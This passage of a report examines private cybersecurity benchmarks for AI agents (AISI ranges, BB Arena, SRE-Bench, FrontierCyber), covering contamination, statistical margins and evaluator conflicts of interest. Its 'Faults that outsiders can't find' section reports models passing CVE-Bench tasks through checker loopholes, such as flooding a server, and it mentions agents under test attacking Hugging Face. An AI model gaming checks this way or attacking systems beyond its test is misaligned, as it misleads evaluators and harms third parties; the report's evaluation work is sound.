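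AI developers also use unpublished challenges in the tests they report with new models, such as Google's in-house set and the ones Anthropic developed with partners. Irregular, which tests models for developers and governments, does some of this testing. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 48 challenges in web attacks, cryptography, reverse engineering and other skills, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 also refers to Irregular's tests. Irregular's design rules call for "pristine challenges", tasks chosen to avoid training contamination.

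The people who train a model may have access to the developer's internal test set even if the public does not. The developer holds both the answers and the training data, so the test stays uncontaminated only if the developer keeps the answers out of the training data.

### AISI's tasks and network ranges

AISI uses narrow tasks, which test individual skills, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists 96 narrow tasks in July 2026, at four levels from technical non-expert to expert. A range called The Last Ones requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

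Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four scores would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three more attempts out of 105 than Mythos Preview. The 95% margin of error on either score would be between about 9 and 20 percentage points, depending on how often repeated attempts at a task have the same result.

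The range results have wide margins of error too. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which gives a margin of about 30 points. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten. More attempts would narrow these margins, but the results would still cover only two networks.

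AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate falls below a given level. At 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Mythos Preview later completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. If nobody had published solutions to these tasks, memorized writeups can't explain the improvement.

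The results also show that a test can become too easy even when it is kept private. The strongest models already get almost perfect scores on AISI's long tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Google's in-house set also became too easy.

### New private labs and programs

BB Arena gives agents no source code or hints. Each lab has four stages, and an agent must prove that it completed all of them. The lab's checker has to record the attack, and the agent's log must contain proof specific to that copy of the lab, so a remembered flag would fail.

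On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 of 100 labs solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. The approximate 95% interval for the leader's solve rate is 14% to 30%, so its one-lab lead is weak evidence that it outperforms the other two. The ranking excludes 11 of the 31 tested configurations because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten labs.

Scores on targets with no published answer can still reflect more than hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12 labs, while the newer GPT-6 Sol solved five. GPT-6 Sol may have stopped too early, since it spent 5.9 minutes on each lab, compared with 10.3 for the older model, and used little more than a third as much text.

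SRE-Bench is a private benchmark for reverse engineering. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging 16,900 lines each. They then added techniques that make the programs harder to analyse and produced 262 compiled versions, with an average of six tasks per version.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 61.4% per version, but completed every task on only 31.5% of the versions. If the versions were independent, the margin of error on the 31.5% figure would be about 6 points. But they come from only 19 programs, and if a model solved or failed all versions of a program together, the margin would be about 21 points. Adding versions of the same program therefore provides less information than adding new programs.

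### Real systems with no planted flaw

The answer to a secret task could still leak. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark Irregular introduced in June 2026, has no answers written in advance. It gives agents real phones, databases and online services with their normal defences. Nobody tells the agents where to look, and the testers don't know whether or where they will find a flaw.

In one challenge, an agent starts as a phone app without special permissions and must read a file in the Downloads folder. Models have looked for system components with the access they needed, taken apart the code of the likely ones and searched for a way to misuse them. The test works as follows:

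1. Irregular fixes the system, the goal and the agent's starting position, tools and budget.
2. Before the run, it predicts the difficulty and places the challenge in one of four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The prediction uses features such as the programming language, the strength of the defences, how closely people have already examined the code and how many steps an attack is likely to need.
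3. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal, which reveals a hidden flag or marker.
4. If it doesn't, reviewers can give partial credit for progress, such as finding a real vulnerability or turning one into part of an attack.
5. Irregular compares the predicted difficulty with the results across the whole suite.

Hidden markers help testers detect progress that the agent doesn't report. For example, a web browser shouldn't be able to see which other apps are on a phone, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past one of the browser's limits. Automatic checks determine whether the agent reached the goal, but experts must judge more complicated partial results. A language model helps analyse the logs, and Irregular calibrates it against expert grades.

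This approach avoids published solutions, but it leaves the difficulty of each challenge uncertain. Testers who plant a flaw can confirm that the challenge is solvable, whereas a failure in FrontierCyber could mean that the agent missed a flaw or that the system has none it could use. A success could mean that the model is strong or that the predicted difficulty was too high. Using model results to correct the predictions makes them harder to treat as an independent measure. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends comparing models across the suite.

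The challenges change as well. Vendors update their software, and a flaw can be secret one week and public the next, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* points out. An agent that finds a new flaw can lead to its disclosure, because Irregular reports new flaws to the vendor and a later advisory could give away the answer.

Irregular therefore records a dated snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules for each evaluation. It warns against comparing one model's June results with another's September results, even on the same snapshot, because the second model might have access to newly published information. Valid comparisons require testing the models at the same time, so an evaluator may have to rerun an older model whenever a new one appears. If the developer has withdrawn the older model, the comparison is no longer possible.

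FrontierCyber also includes old software versions with known flaws. Irregular labels these targets separately because they test the ability to exploit flaws rather than discover them. Even in current software, a model may know the source code and past flaws of open-source components such as FFmpeg and PostgreSQL, though a human attacker may know them too.

Irregular has described the first results only in general terms, which makes them difficult to assess. Models reached some goals, made partial progress on others and found previously unknown flaws. In one phone challenge, a model combined several vulnerabilities to access private information. These demonstrations are useful, but they don't include success rates to compare with those on public benchmarks.

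Other targets are simpler to score. According to Yan, the work on SCONE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on smart contracts, also included scans by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 of 2,849 newly deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. On a copy of a blockchain, a tester can confirm a theft by checking whether the agent's balance rose, without knowing beforehand how the agent might steal the money.

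### The same models on public and private tests

The table compares three models on two tests built from public material and one whose tasks AISI hasn't released. Mythos Preview's Cybench score comes from Anthropic's run of 35 tasks. The two GPT models' scores come from Dreadnode's runs on 23 medium-difficulty tasks, which had no rule against looking up solutions.

| Model | Cybench | ExploitGym (898 tasks) | AISI expert-level tasks |
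|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 17.5% (157) | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% (19 of 23) | 13.4% (120) | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% (10 of 23) | 6.0% (54) | 52.4% |

All three models did far better on AISI's tasks than on ExploitGym, even though ExploitGym supplies a description of each flaw and code that triggers it. The published information evidently didn't make up for the difficulty of turning a crash into a complete attack. Because difficulty can affect scores this much, Mythos Preview's 31-point drop from Cybench to AISI's tasks doesn't necessarily come from missing public solutions.

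Scores can differ just as much between two private tests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12% of BB Arena's labs and completed 31.5% of SRE-Bench's program versions. If both sets were unseen, contamination contributed nothing to that 20-point gap. AISI found a similar disagreement between its own tests, where DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on The Last Ones.

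Comparing models' rankings removes some of the effect of difficulty. A model that has memorized public solutions should do worse relative to its rivals on private tasks. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 4.1 points on ExploitGym but trailed it by 2.8 points on AISI's tasks, which fits this pattern. But the AISI difference is well within the margin of error, and the two tests require different skills. The Mythos Preview score also probably came from an earlier version of the model than the one that later completed both ranges.

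Changes over time are more informative, because rising scores on public tests and flat scores on equally difficult private ones would strongly suggest contamination. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* instead reports a significant improvement on private challenges that models had almost never solved before. Together with AISI's results, this is good evidence that much of the recent progress is real, though it doesn't show how much of any particular public score comes from memorization.

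To measure the effect of exposure, an evaluator could write 200 tasks to the same standard and publish a random 100 with solutions. Suppose a later model solves 80% of the published tasks and 65% of the unpublished ones. Because the split is random, the two sets are unlikely to differ much in difficulty, so the 15-point gap is an estimate of the effect of exposure, with an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 27 points. As a further check, the evaluator could test a model trained before publication, which should show no such gap.

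CAISI's version of CVE-Bench already combines public and private tasks, but nothing suggests that they were split at random. It is also too small for a reliable comparison between the two groups. If eight of the 15 tasks in CAISI's log review were public and seven private, a model with a success rate near 50% would have to show a gap of about 51 percentage points between the groups to rule out chance.

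Zhang reports that controlled experiments on SRE-Bench confirmed the need for both contamination control and realistic program size. Controlled experiments can vary one feature at a time, which makes them a better comparison than one between two unrelated benchmarks. Given the finding about size, replacing a small public program with a large private one does not isolate the effect of exposure.

### Faults that outsiders can't find

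Secrecy makes it harder to discover that a task is broken. CAISI found that models could pass several of its CVE-Bench tasks without using the intended flaw. One task required a request crafted to trap the server in an endless loop, but GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data. It passed because the checker tested only whether the server had stopped responding.

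Claude Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and o1) also passed tasks without exploiting the intended CVE. Some tasks had loopholes that several models found. None of these passes involved a published solution, but they would still make the models look better at exploiting known flaws than they were.

The developers of the public CVE-Bench had meanwhile found loopholes themselves and released a corrected version, which CAISI planned to adopt. Public scrutiny thus helped improve a partly private test, but outsiders can't check tasks they have never seen. If InterCode and EVMbench had been secret, nobody outside the original teams could have found that 113 of InterCode's 224 Bash tasks were unusable, or disputed four of EVMbench's flaws.

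Readers of private test results therefore have to trust the evaluator's checks as well as its scores. AISI says it is open-sourcing parts of the research software behind its evaluations. This can help others find errors in the software without exposing the tasks, but it can't help them find wrong answers in tasks that remain secret.

### What developers can learn from repeated tests

An outside evaluator can expose a secret test by running it through the model developer's servers, which receive the instructions, any files the agent reads and the output of its commands. A complete log may also contain a working solution. Whether any of this reaches later training data depends on the developer's retention rules and its agreement with the evaluator.

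Evaluators can test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without sending tasks to the developers' servers. AISI did this in its July study by not using the developers' own services for the open-weight models, though it mentions that choice only as a reason its cost estimates might be off. For a closed model, AISI has to use the developer's servers unless the developer provides another arrangement.

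Repeated testing can inflate scores even if the tasks never leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a site where people vote on chatbot answers, found undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of results. A developer that tests many versions and reports only the best one can get a higher score by chance.

Suppose ten versions of a model each have an independent 50% chance of solving every task in a 20-task private suite. The best version will score about 67% on average, a gain of 17 points even though no version has memorized answers or improved in ability. A larger suite would reduce this effect, as would requiring developers to report every version they test.

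Evaluators also have a reason to reuse old tasks. AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks in the July study so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. Replacing those tasks would have reduced exposure but prevented that comparison.

### When evaluators sell to developers

The groups that can write difficult security tests often have other business with AI companies. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes Irregular as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. The firm also helped build AISI's advanced tasks. This shared expertise can improve the tests, but developers and governments may rely on similar challenges or on the same people's judgement. Their scores would then be less independent than they appear.

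BB Arena's operator advertises "Black-box labs for AI training" on the same site as the leaderboard. If it sold one of the 100 test labs to a developer, that lab would no longer be an unseen task for the developer's models. Selling different labs would be safer, but models could still learn habits or tricks that the same authors used in the test. A check for copied tasks could miss this distributional contamination. The advertisement shows a conflict of interest but doesn't show that a leak has occurred.

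Bugcrowd (2026) sells AI developers practice environments built from flaws in open-source software, and says it has hundreds of thousands of these environments. It also runs ExploitBench, a test on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, a Bugcrowd executive called ExploitBench "the first independent benchmark" of its kind. The scores may still be valid, but the company would need to show that its practice tasks don't overlap with the test.

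Scale AI also sells training data and cyber tests. The company says in *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* that it keeps these products separate from its benchmark test sets. An outside audit would make that promise easier to trust. The incentive to sell is considerable. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI labs, including practice environments for skills such as hacking.

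### Custody, retirement and delayed publication

An independent organisation can keep the tasks private and run every official test. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on abstract reasoning puzzles, does this with a hidden test set. It verifies a score only if the model has gone through its official process, and an academic panel checks the methods. A cybersecurity benchmark could also have reviewers from several institutions check for faulty tasks under confidentiality agreements, without making the solutions public.

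Governments can restrict access further. Axios reported that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to establish a classified process for testing frontier models. Classification would make leaks less likely but leave outsiders with very little to check. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under test suggests that whoever holds the answers also needs to protect them from the models.

Even if an independent custodian holds the tasks, running them through a closed model on the developer's servers can expose them to the developer. The custodian could require the developer to delete the logs, or run the model on hardware that the developer can't inspect. In 2025, Irregular and Anthropic published a paper on running AI models with confidential computing, which shields data while a computer processes it. Such a system might keep the tasks secret from the developer during testing, if the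 agent's tools and logs were also protected.

Evaluators can also set a date or number of tests, before a task's first use, after which it no longer counts towards new scores. This limits the damage from gradual exposure, but replacing tasks takes a lot of work. SRE-Bench took 5,000 hours, or more than 260 hours per program. Keeping a few old tasks alongside the new ones would help evaluators compare scores across versions, although the old tasks would have the greatest risk of exposure.

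Publishing retired tasks would let outsiders examine them for errors and rerun the tests, but it would also end the protection that keeping them private had provided. To prove that nobody had changed a task after seeing the results, the evaluator could publish the task's cryptographic hash at the start. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. Readers could later check that the released task had the same hash.

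Evaluators have to wait to publish attacks on real systems until vendors have had time to fix the flaws. They could still release the date of the run, the software version, the rules and the number of attempts immediately. Readers would then know which systems the agents failed to break, as well as which successes produced a new CVE.

### Exposure facts

| Fact | CAISI's CVE-Bench | AISI's tasks and ranges | BB Arena | SRE-Bench | FrontierCyber |
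|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Some tasks from public CVE-Bench, plus private ones | Narrow tasks, some built with security firms, and simulated networks | 100 labs based on the operator's security research | 19 programs written for the test | Real devices and software |
| Year published | 2025 for CAISI's log review | 2026 for the results above | 2026 for the results above | 2026 | 2026 |
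| Full solution public | Possibly for the public tasks; the CVEs are known | Not in AISI's reports | No, according to the operator | No, the programs are private | Not when a discovery challenge begins; some separate tasks use known flaws |
| Answer is a fixed string | No, the checker looks for an effect on the server | Flags for the narrow tasks; completed steps for the ranges | No, proof is specific to each copy of a lab | Automatic grading with a definite result | A hidden flag or marker for success; reviewers judge partial progress |
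| Guards against exposure | Some private tasks; transcript review | Tasks not released with the results | Private labs; no source code or hints | Private programs written from scratch | No planted flaw; dated snapshots; models compared at the same time |
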